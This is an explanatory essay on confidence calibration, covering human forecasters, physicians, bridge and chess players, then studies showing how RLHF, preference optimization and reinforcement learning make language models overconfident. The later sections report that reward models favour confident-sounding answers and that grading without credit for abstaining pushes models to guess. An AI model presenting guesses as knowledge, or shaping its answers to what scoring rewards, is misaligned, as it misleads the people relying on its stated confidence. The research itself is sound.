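People can be just as sure of a wrong answer as of a right one. The brain's confidence signal makes some answers feel more certain than others, but people can't work out from the feeling alone how often such answers are right. They have to find out how their earlier judgements turned out.

Feedback is most useful if it comes promptly, while the judge still remembers why she was confident, and if it is unambiguous, so that she can't count a miss as a near-success. It also has to be frequent. A perfectly calibrated judge who makes ten claims at 90% has a 7% chance of seeing three or more fail, so ten outcomes are weak evidence about her calibration. She needs a record of the probability she stated, because someone who only said "probably" can decide afterwards that she meant 60% or 95%, depending on what happened.

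### Weather forecasters, physicians and bridge players

Weather forecasters get feedback of this kind almost every day. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to every weather prediction to show how likely it was to be right. Seventy years later, *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the research and found that forecasters, who typically had several years' experience of stating probabilities, were quite well calibrated. Most other people were badly calibrated and usually overconfident.

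Psychologists often contrast weather forecasters with physicians. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) reports that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia in patients who possibly had it. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes figures for both professions from the book *Risk Intelligence*. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time, but when physicians gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 15% of the patients had it.

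The physicians recognised which symptoms were better predictors of pneumonia, and they appeared to correctly use information about how common it was. They went wrong in turning what they knew into a probability. Poor feedback is a plausible reason. A weather forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained, while a physician may never hear what happened to a patient who didn't come back. But the two jobs also differ in other ways. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a cautious physician may state a high number to justify a test.

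In bridge, the side that wins the bidding commits itself to winning a certain number of rounds of play, called tricks. In a 1987 study, Gideon Keren asked players for the probability that this side would succeed. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Both groups see the result within minutes, so prompt and clear feedback isn't enough by itself. Experts may learn more from it because they have to estimate such chances to bid well.

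Even in bridge, calibration on one question doesn't guarantee calibration on another. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, competitive players predicted their results before each session and learned afterwards how accurate their predictions were. They knew how good they were compared with others and remembered their past results without bias, but they still kept predicting better results than they got.

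In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from opposing schools, asked when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters. They agreed that intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn those regularities. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

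These are conditions for accurate intuition. Calibration requires less, because a judge whose cues are useless can still be calibrated by stating the base rate. But she first has to learn that her cues are useless, and without feedback she may never find out.

### Training people in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can provide the feedback that most jobs lack. In two experiments, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained 24 people with tests of 200 general-knowledge questions. Participants chose between two answers, stated the probability that their choice was right, and received individual feedback on their calibration after each test. Those who had three sessions showed the same pattern of learning as those who had eleven. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some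 tasks before training.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested some of these people three to twelve months later and compared them with untrained people and eight experts. The experts were researchers and assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people.

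| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Reliability term (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Share of answers given with certainty | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal is 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

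The experts knew that people tend to be overconfident, and they overcorrected. The trained group had the best calibration, but it was no better than the untrained group at adjusting its confidence to the difficulty of the questions. The last row of the table shows this adjustment as the difference in confidence between easy and hard questions divided by the difference in accuracy. A value of 0.30 means that confidence fell by only 3 points when accuracy fell by 10.

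Training therefore seems to have taught people to state lower numbers in general, without making them better at recognising hard questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out that the trained group may have been lucky, because the new test was about as hard as the tests it had trained on. The group would probably have been less well calibrated on a much easier or harder test.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) later argued in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that such training may be misguided altogether. Dawid's theorem assumes that the forecaster learns every outcome before her next forecast. They showed that without this feedback, she can expect to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose a physician thinks that either 10% or 30% of this winter's coughing patients have pneumonia, and considers both rates equally likely. Her best estimate for each patient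 is 20%. If she never learns any outcomes, she will keep saying 20% and be off by 10 points whichever rate is right. With feedback, she would soon discover the right rate.

This is a good reason not to treat every miscalibrated person as irrational. But it is a weaker objection to training, because people who rely on the physician's estimates would benefit from better ones even if the old ones were reasonable.

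### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test of calibration outside the laboratory came from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited members of the public to forecast world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the team's forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. A typical question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011.

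The tournament met most of the conditions for useful feedback. Every question had a clear rule for deciding the answer. Forecasters recorded a probability for each possible outcome and could update it whenever they liked, and their Brier scores appeared on leaderboards.

Forecasters gave the outcome they thought most likely an average probability of 65.4%, and it occurred 63.3% of the time. They were overconfident by 2.1 points, although the paper's abstract gives 3%. An earlier review of laboratory studies had found average overconfidence of 9 points, and Philip Tetlock's study of political experts had found 12.

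Moore and colleagues also randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, to use statistical models where possible, and to watch for overconfidence and excessive caution. It included a practice test with feedback on their confidence.

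| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mainly lowered confidence, while teamwork mainly raised accuracy. Training had a statistically clear effect on people working alone, but teamwork had no statistically clear effect on the overconfidence of untrained people. The benefit of training lasted the whole forecasting year. This is more encouraging than the limited transfer in the earlier experiments, perhaps because forecasters kept getting feedback on the same kind of question.

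How much the feedback itself helped is less clear, because every forecaster received it, leaving no comparison group. Forecasters with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one, although they should have been if the feedback had been essential. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and note that calibration was good from the start. The forecasters were also unusually well educated and motivated, and many spent several hours a week on the task.

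Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters with the meteorologists Murphy and Winkler studied in 1977, whose next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13. The tournament forecasters scored 0.14 in the last week of each question and 0.10 on the last day. These scores aren't directly comparable, because many political questions are nearly settled by their last day. The small gap between the tournament forecasters' confidence and their accuracy is better evidence that they were well calibrated.

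### Chess players who know their ratings

Chess players get some of the best feedback available in any activity. Each tournament player has an Elo rating, a public number that goes up after good results and down after bad ones. The difference D between two players' ratings predicts the first player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

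*Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, who had an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, the players claimed an ability 89 points above their actual rating. Under the Elo formula, a player who is 89 points stronger than an opponent has an expected score of 62.5%, so these players expected to beat opponents with the same rating comfortably.

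A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed, which suggests that most of the overconfidence wasn't due to ratings lagging behind recent improvement. Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and top-rated players were calibrated. Heck and colleagues found this pattern in every social and demographic group they examined.

The result shows that years of accurate feedback don't guarantee an accurate view of oneself. It doesn't show that feedback on stated probabilities is useless, because a chess player doesn't normally write down the score she expects and compare it with what happened. She can blame a loss on tiredness or bad luck and go on believing that she is underrated. The bridge players in *Unskilled and optimistic* did make explicit predictions, so their case is harder to reconcile with trust in feedback.

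### Three kinds of overconfidence

The forecasters and the chess players were also answering different questions. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three errors that researchers have called by the same name:

- Overestimation is thinking that one has performed better, or is more able, than is really the case. A student who got three answers right and thinks she got five has overestimated her score.
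- Overplacement is rating oneself too highly compared with others. A student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her has overplaced herself.
- Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. A student who is 90% sure that the Nile is between 5,000 and 5,500 kilometres long has overprecise beliefs if such ranges contain the truth only half the time.

Overprecision is the most persistent of these errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported in 1976 that when people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside them. Moore and Healy found cases of people underestimating their scores or their rank, but no clear case of people giving ranges that were too wide.

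Many studies can't separate overestimation from overprecision. If someone is too sure that she picked the right one of two answers, she has overestimated her performance on that question and is also too certain of what she knows.

| Study | What people judged | Error it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff | Whether a chosen answer was right | Overestimation and overprecision together |
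| Moore and colleagues, forecasts | Whether the likeliest outcome would occur | Overestimation and overprecision together |
| Moore and colleagues, self-ratings | Their expertise compared with other forecasters | Overplacement |
| Heck and colleagues | Their own chess ability | Overestimation, and indirectly overplacement |
| *Unskilled and optimistic* | Their results in a bridge session | Overestimation |

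The chess study belongs in two categories because a rating is meaningful only relative to other players' ratings. The physicians' error doesn't fit neatly into any category because it concerned their patients' chances of having a disease rather than their own performance.

People can make one of these errors without the others. In the second year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters rated their expertise on each question by saying which fifth of the group they belonged to, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average should have been 3, but it was 2.44. These forecasters were slightly too sure of their forecasts, but on average they underestimated their expertise relative to the group.

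Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about other people's. A sensible person therefore keeps her estimate of her own score close to what she expected beforehand, and her estimate of other people's scores even closer. Suppose everyone expects to get 5 out of 10 in a quiz. After the quiz, each person moves her estimate of her own score three quarters of the way from 5 to her actual score, and her estimate of the others' scores half of the way.

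If the quiz is so easy that everyone gets 9, each person will think she got 8 and the others 7. She underestimates her own score but still believes she did better than everyone else. If the quiz is so hard that everyone gets 1, each person will think she got 2 and the others 3. She overestimates her own score but believes she did worse than everyone else. The tournament questions were difficult, so the forecasters' low opinion of their own expertise fits this pattern.

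The theory is less convincing for chess, because tournament players can look up their own and their opponents' ratings and have little need to guess how they compare. In field surveys of poker and chess tournaments, Santos-Pinto (2022) also found that players overestimated how well they would do relative to others. For the chess players, wishful thinking seems a likelier explanation than a lack of information.

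### How people lose calibration

More information can make people worse calibrated if it increases their confidence without improving their accuracy. In an experiment by Stuart Oskamp, which Moore and colleagues recount, psychologists grew more confident in their conclusions as they learned more about a patient's life, but their accuracy did not increase to match. A detailed life story can make an explanation feel convincing even if most of the details are irrelevant to the question.

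This doesn't happen with all information. In the Good Judgment Project, confidence and accuracy rose together as each question approached its closing date. News about an election or a treaty usually bears directly on the outcome, and even the passing of time is informative, because an event that hasn't happened yet has fewer days left to happen.

People can also lose calibration when they see outcomes only for cases they have selected. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray for patients they already thought likely to have pneumonia. Most also seemed to have a threshold above which they acted as though the patient had the disease. Treating patients this way is sensible, but it makes it harder for physicians to learn how accurate their judgements are. A physician may never hear about the pneumonia she missed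 in a patient she didn't X-ray. If she prescribes antibiotics without an X-ray, a patient who only had a cold will get better, and she may take his recovery as proof that her diagnosis was right.

The same problem affects anyone who chooses among applicants. Suppose a manager interviews 100 people and hires the 20 she likes best, and 16 of them do well. She may conclude that her judgement is 80% reliable. But if 64 of the 80 people she rejected would also have done well, she would have had the same success by picking names at random. She can't discover this, because she never sees how the rejected applicants perform.

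Finally, people may learn to sound more certain than they should because others reward them for it. Moore and colleagues suggest that experts who appear in the media or sell books gain more from bold claims than the tournament's volunteers did. Tetlock's political experts were more than 20 points overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own fields, but only about 3 points overconfident about short-term outcomes in other fields. Rewards for boldness could explain part of this difference. Another likely reason is that long-term forecasts are harder and feedback on them takes years.

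Groups can create similar pressure, since the most confident members often have the most influence. Moore and colleagues think their online teams avoided this because the members were strangers whose only goal was accuracy. They didn't test this explanation, and it might not hold for coworkers who have to get along.

### The hard-easy effect and random noise

The hard-easy effect complicates comparisons of overconfidence between groups. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that their untrained participants would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% of the answers right, compared with 63% for the trained group and 58% for the experts. A researcher could therefore make any of these groups look overconfident by choosing harder questions, or underconfident by choosing easier ones.

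Some questions are also deceptive. Many people may confidently choose Ireland when asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A test with too many questions like this will make almost anyone look overconfident.

Part of the hard-easy effect can come from how researchers sort the questions. If they call a question hard because few participants got it right, some questions will end up in the hard group through bad luck alone, and confidence on them will look too high. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided this by setting the difficulty in advance, assuming that a question about two cities is harder if the cities have similar populations. Participants got 81.4% of the easy questions and 57.8% of the hard ones right, and the effect was still strong. Most of the untrained participants were overconfident, yet 10 of the 12 were underconfident on the easy questions.

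In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu raised a more general objection to the evidence, arguing that random noise in judgements could make people look overconfident even if they had no tendency to exaggerate.

Suppose a woman answers 300 questions. She has a 60% chance of being right on 100 of them, 70% on another 100, and 80% on the rest, and her private beliefs match these chances exactly. But whenever she states a probability, she is equally likely to say a number 10 points too high or 10 points too low. Her results will look like this on average:

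| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 60% |
| 60% | 50 | 70% |
| 70% | 100 | 70% |
| 80% | 50 | 70% |
| 90% | 50 | 80% |

She seems overconfident when she says 80% or 90%, and underconfident when she says 50% or 60%. This happens because her highest numbers include many cases where the noise pushed her upward. Her probabilities are miscalibrated, so anyone who relies on them should correct for this. But this doesn't show that she thinks too highly of herself, since her average confidence and her accuracy are both exactly 70%.

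Noise can also raise average confidence near the 50% end of the scale. If someone has no idea which of two answers is right, noise may make one seem 60% likely. She will choose that answer and state 60%, but be right only half the time. When she is certain, noise can only lower the number she states. Noise near the limits of the scale can therefore produce some of the hard-easy effect by itself.

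This argument weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. In the Good Judgment Project, events that forecasters called certain happened only 84% of the time, while events they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time. Some of the shortfall at 100% is probably noise, since a mistaken forecast of 100% can only be too high. The argument also applies to the physicians' result of 15%, because if few patients have a disease, even random errors will put many healthy patients among those with the highest estimates.

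Noise in the ratings is a poor explanation for the chess players' average error of 89 points. It could make low-rated players seem to overestimate themselves, because some of them are better than their ratings. But it should also make high-rated players seem to underestimate themselves by a similar amount, so the two effects should largely cancel out in the average.

Random noise doesn't fully explain overprecision either. Suppose a person's uncertainty follows a bell curve, and she tries to give a range that contains the truth 98% of the time. If she adds random noise to each end of the range, with a standard deviation as large as that of her uncertainty, the truth will fall outside about 10% of the time instead of 2%. To reach even 20%, the lowest figure that Lichtenstein and colleagues reported, the noise would have to be about one and a half times as large as her uncertainty.

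## How post-training makes language models overconfident

Language models, like people, can learn to sound too sure if feedback rewards it. In 2023 OpenAI compared GPT-4, since superseded, before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D closely matched how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities no longer matched closely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's diagrams of both results.

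### Base models and assistants on the same questions

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison with six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each has a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which its developer post-trained to follow requests. The researchers used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave the answer letters.

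Assistants normally receive text in a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. To find out whether this format causes the overconfidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also gave the instruction-tuned models the questions as plain text. The averages over the six models were:

| Version | Correct answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
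| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE, so it accounts for only a small part of the increase in ECE. The Brier score also got worse, which means the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

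Calibration worsened much more in some models than in others. ECE rose only from 0.06 to 0.11 in the larger Llama model, but from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smaller Gemma model. A model that was completely certain of every answer it chose would have an ECE equal to its error rate. The smaller Gemma model got 42% of the questions wrong, which matches its ECE, so it was almost completely certain of its answers.

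Some of this overconfidence arises late in the computation. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared a Llama base model with its instruction-tuned version by converting the activations at each layer into probabilities for the possible answers. When both versions chose the same answer, these probabilities stayed similar through most of the network, but the instruction-tuned version ended with higher confidence. When they chose different answers, the probabilities diverged sharply at a middle layer. Post-training therefore seems to inflate confidence in some answers without changing how the model reaches them, and to change the processing for other questions.

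### A bias towards the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a multiple-choice question with an answer in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. They did this for all four options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong.

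The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in their own turn. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 when the models stated a percentage, and 27 when they chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". GPT-5.2, the one closed model in the study, showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. If the main influence here had been sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree too readily with the user, the models would have been more confident in the user's answers.

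People make a similar inference in Fleming and Daw's second-order model, and it is sound because a person's answer comes from evidence that she can't otherwise consult. The inference was unsound in this experiment because the researchers had put the answers in the model's turn, so the multiple-choice results may overstate the bias in ordinary use. But the bias also appeared on open-ended questions and mathematics problems without listed options, where the average difference was between 7 and 20 points.

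The finding suggests that copying the model's answer into a user's message and asking how likely it is to be right could reduce overconfidence. On the multiple-choice questions, ECE was 0.10 to 0.26 lower on average when the answer appeared in the user's turn, but some overconfidence remained. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's.

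### Reward models that prefer confident answers

The bias towards a model's own answers doesn't explain why post-training harms calibration in the first place. One proposed cause is the reward model used in RLHF, which learns from pairs of answers in which people have preferred one to the other. If it gives the two answers scores R₁ and R₂, its estimate of the chance that people prefer answer 1 is

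1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

When a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the scores so that the model assigns a higher probability to the preferences people expressed. If people tend to choose answers that sound more certain, the model will learn to give those answers higher scores, whether or not they are true.

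Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models with pairs of identical answers, adding a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the answer. When the researchers instead gave a high score to the answer people had rejected and a low score to the one people had preferred, the reward models chose the rejected answer far more often than they had without scores.

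Leng and colleagues then trained Llama and Mistral models against ordinary reward models. This generally improved accuracy, but it raised ECE and lowered AUROC. The trained models' stated confidence was therefore too high and a poorer guide to which answers were right.

The link between the two experiments is not very direct, because the prompts in this training didn't ask for confidence scores and the reward models' preference for high scores therefore had little chance to affect the results. A more general preference for confident wording could still have had an effect, but Leng and colleagues didn't test this or measure what human raters prefer. The better evidence for a link is that calibration error fell when they corrected the reward model's bias and repeated the training.

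### How training concentrates probability

Preference training can also make a model overconfident by moving almost all the probability to one answer. Xiao and colleagues proposed this in 2025 and called it "preference collapse". As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise it, a model trained to satisfy human preferences starts to ignore other answers that may be right.

The mathematics of direct preference optimization shows how this can happen. For each answer, let r be its probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability before training began. The penalty for a pair of answers is

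−ln σ(β · ln(r_preferred / r_rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, with lower values allowing larger changes. If the model initially gives two answers, A and B, equal probability, and 70% of raters prefer A, the average penalty is lowest when the model's odds of A over B are (7/3)^(1/β) to 1. When β is 1, these match the raters' odds of 7 to 3. When β is 0.1, they are about 4,800 to 1, so the model gives A a probability of 99.98% compared with B, although 30% of raters preferred B.

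The penalty is a proper score for predicting which answer raters prefer. But Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong* that predicting preferences isn't the same as giving each answer an accurate probability. Calibration was clearly worse after this step in the three Mistral versions that Nakkiran and colleagues compared.

Rewards for right answers create a similar pressure. Consider questions on which a model's evidence makes one answer 60% likely to be right and another 40% likely. If the model gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the time, it will be right on

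0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of these questions. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will be right on 60%. Training for reward therefore favours the second policy, but that policy removes the variation between answers that made semantic confidence informative. The model's semantic confidence is now 100%, and it is still wrong on 40% of the questions.

Xie and colleagues make the same argument about common reinforcement learning algorithms. An answer with even a slightly higher reward than the alternatives gains probability at every update, so after many updates its probability can approach 100%. The size of the change depends on how long training lasts and how tightly the algorithm limits each update, so the argument explains only the direction.

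### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues connect overconfidence with hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. They argue that base models will make such statements even if every sentence in their training text is true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Imagine a collection of statements in which half are true ones from the training text's distribution and half are random false ones. A base model can serve as a classifier for this collection if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that

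share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × (classification error) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of possible true statements, E is the number of possible false ones, and δ measures the model's miscalibration at that threshold.

For a person's birthday, there are 364 false dates for every true one, so V/E is very small. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, no classifier trained on it can do better than chance, so the classification error is 50%. The formula then implies that nearly every date a calibrated model writes will be wrong.

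The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how often this happens. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. By this reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already made a simpler version of this argument, and noted that post-training reduces hallucinations but worsens calibration.

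The bound assumes that δ is small, which Kalai and colleagues justify with the same kind of argument about training loss that Nakkiran and colleagues use. But δ measures calibration at only one threshold, so a model could have a small δ and still be badly calibrated at others. The result also allows for AI systems that never hallucinate. A program could look up answers in a database and otherwise reply "I don't know", but it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

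A model can make these errors without being overconfident. A base model that doesn't know a birthday can spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates, so any date it gives is almost certainly wrong, but the model is still calibrated. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The disagreement between its answers was a sign of uncertainty, but it still answered every time.

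Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models for this failure to abstain. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the chance that a guess is right, the expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so any guess with a positive chance of being right pays. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays can expect about 2.7 points, while one that admits its ignorance gets none. In a survey of ten popular tests, Kalai and colleagues found nine that graded this way. The other used a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" could still score lower than a fairly good answer with false statements in it.

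They argue that adding special tests for hallucination won't solve the problem while the main tests still penalise honesty. They would instead add a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions of existing tests. A right answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" would still earn 0, but a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

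which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with a threshold of 90% it costs 9.

The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that test grading explains today's hallucinations is harder to establish, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different grading rules and compare the results. However, the simplest form of RLVR does build the same incentive to guess into training, because it gives no reward for abstaining.

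The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overconfident statements. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model loses nothing by writing "my best guess is 3 July, but I'm only 1% sure". Guessing becomes overconfidence only if the model presents the guess as knowledge, and doing so doesn't change its score.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

If the type of reward is the problem, supervised fine-tuning should do less harm, because it trains a model on example answers with the same logarithmic score as pretraining. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared it with RLVR in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

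The tasks were answering commonsense questions and judging whether requests were safe. For each task, the researchers trained the models on 500 examples and tested them on the same kind of data and on a second data set they hadn't trained on. Supervised models learned to give the answer immediately, while the models trained with RLVR reasoned first. Confidence was the probability of the token that stated the final answer. These are the averages over the three models and four data sets:

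| Training | Correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.0% | 0.133 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most accurate models and somewhat reduced ECE. But the models' confidence stayed close to 100%, so most of this reduction came from higher accuracy. The starting models were already very overconfident, probably because they had been through post-training. Xie and colleagues say that the last stage of Qwen3's original training was reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that more reinforcement learning failed to fix the overconfidence, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it.

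To see why, Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 answers to each training question from the starting models. In at least 94% of these samples, the final answer token had a probability above 99%. Reinforcement learning can only favour some of a model's outputs over others, and these models produced almost none with moderate confidence.

They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different answer on another question. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases and usually gave it a probability close to 100% again. The final token's probability therefore seems to carry little information about whether the answer is right. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", the next letter is easy to predict even if the reasoning is bad.

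The uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model happens to write. Its overall probability of giving answer B is

P(B) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(B | reasoning),

summed over all the reasoning it might produce. If 40 of 64 samples argue for B and 24 argue for C, the final token may have a probability of 99% every time, but the model's semantic confidence in B is only about 62%. A high token probability after reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model has no uncertainty about its answer.

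This also complicates the comparison between the two kinds of training. The supervised models answered without any reasoning, so their final token didn't repeat a conclusion they had already written. Some of their advantage in calibration may come from that difference rather than from the logarithmic score.

Xie and colleagues made a somewhat fairer comparison by training one Qwen3 model on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization. For classification tasks, they measured confidence using the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels. For open-ended questions, they used a version of P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the possible answers. Across seven tests, supervised fine-tuning raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. The other two methods made confidence less reliable.

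The training data included practice in judging answers as correct or incorrect, which directly prepared the supervised model for the test. The other two models had the same data but didn't benefit from it in the same way.

Supervised training can still harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Zhu and colleagues named instruction tuning and artificial training data as major causes of miscalibration. The logarithmic score rewards a model for matching its examples, so a model trained on examples that always sound certain will learn to sound certain too.

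Post-training doesn't always ruin calibration. When Xie and colleagues tested five publicly available post-trained models, one of them, GLM-4, had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04 on three of the four classification tests. But its ECE was 0.315 on trivia questions without supporting text, where it had to judge its own answers.

### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

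Some evidence seems to point the other way. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants built on the same underlying models. All the models worked through each question step by step, assessed their confidence, and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The questions came from two trivia collections and four sets of harder multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

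On one trivia collection, a Qwen assistant had an ECE of 0.129, while a reasoning model based on the same Qwen model had an ECE of 0.042. Their accuracy was almost the same (71.8% and 72.7%), but the assistant put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. On the other trivia collection, a GLM reasoning model was 7 points less accurate than its assistant counterpart, but it had a lower ECE (0.209 instead of 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 instead of 0.643). The reasoning models' better calibration was therefore not just a result of knowing more answers.

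Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way reasoning models consider alternatives, check their work and change direction. The reasoning models became better calibrated as their reasoning went on, which didn't happen with ordinary assistants. Their calibration got significantly worse when the researchers removed this exploratory behaviour from the reasoning. Ordinary assistants also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt showed them how to reason this way, but telling models to reason about their confidence helped only a little.

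These results are compatible with the evidence that post-training damages calibration, partly because the studies compared different models. Yoon and colleagues used instruction-tuned assistants as their baseline, and these tend to be overconfident already. A reasoning model can improve on such an assistant and still be worse calibrated than the base model, which they didn't test. The reasoning models were also far from perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.2 on the second trivia collection. Not all of them had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. R1-Distill, the Qwen reasoning model in the example above, learned by imitating text from another reasoning model, which is a form of supervised training.

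The two studies also measured confidence differently. Yaldiz and colleagues used the probability of a token that repeats a conclusion, whereas Yoon and colleagues used a rating the model wrote after exploring its doubts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tian and colleagues in which the stated confidence of RLHF-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' own experiments, stated percentages were badly calibrated even for base models, but the models had to rate all four options without any reasoning.

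The type of question also matters. Yoon and colleagues noticed that on multiple-choice questions, ordinary assistants tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest one. A missing answer was a useful sign of error that open-ended questions don't provide, which probably explains why some of these assistants had a higher AUROC than the reasoning models on those tests.

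## How calibration is lost once a system is in use

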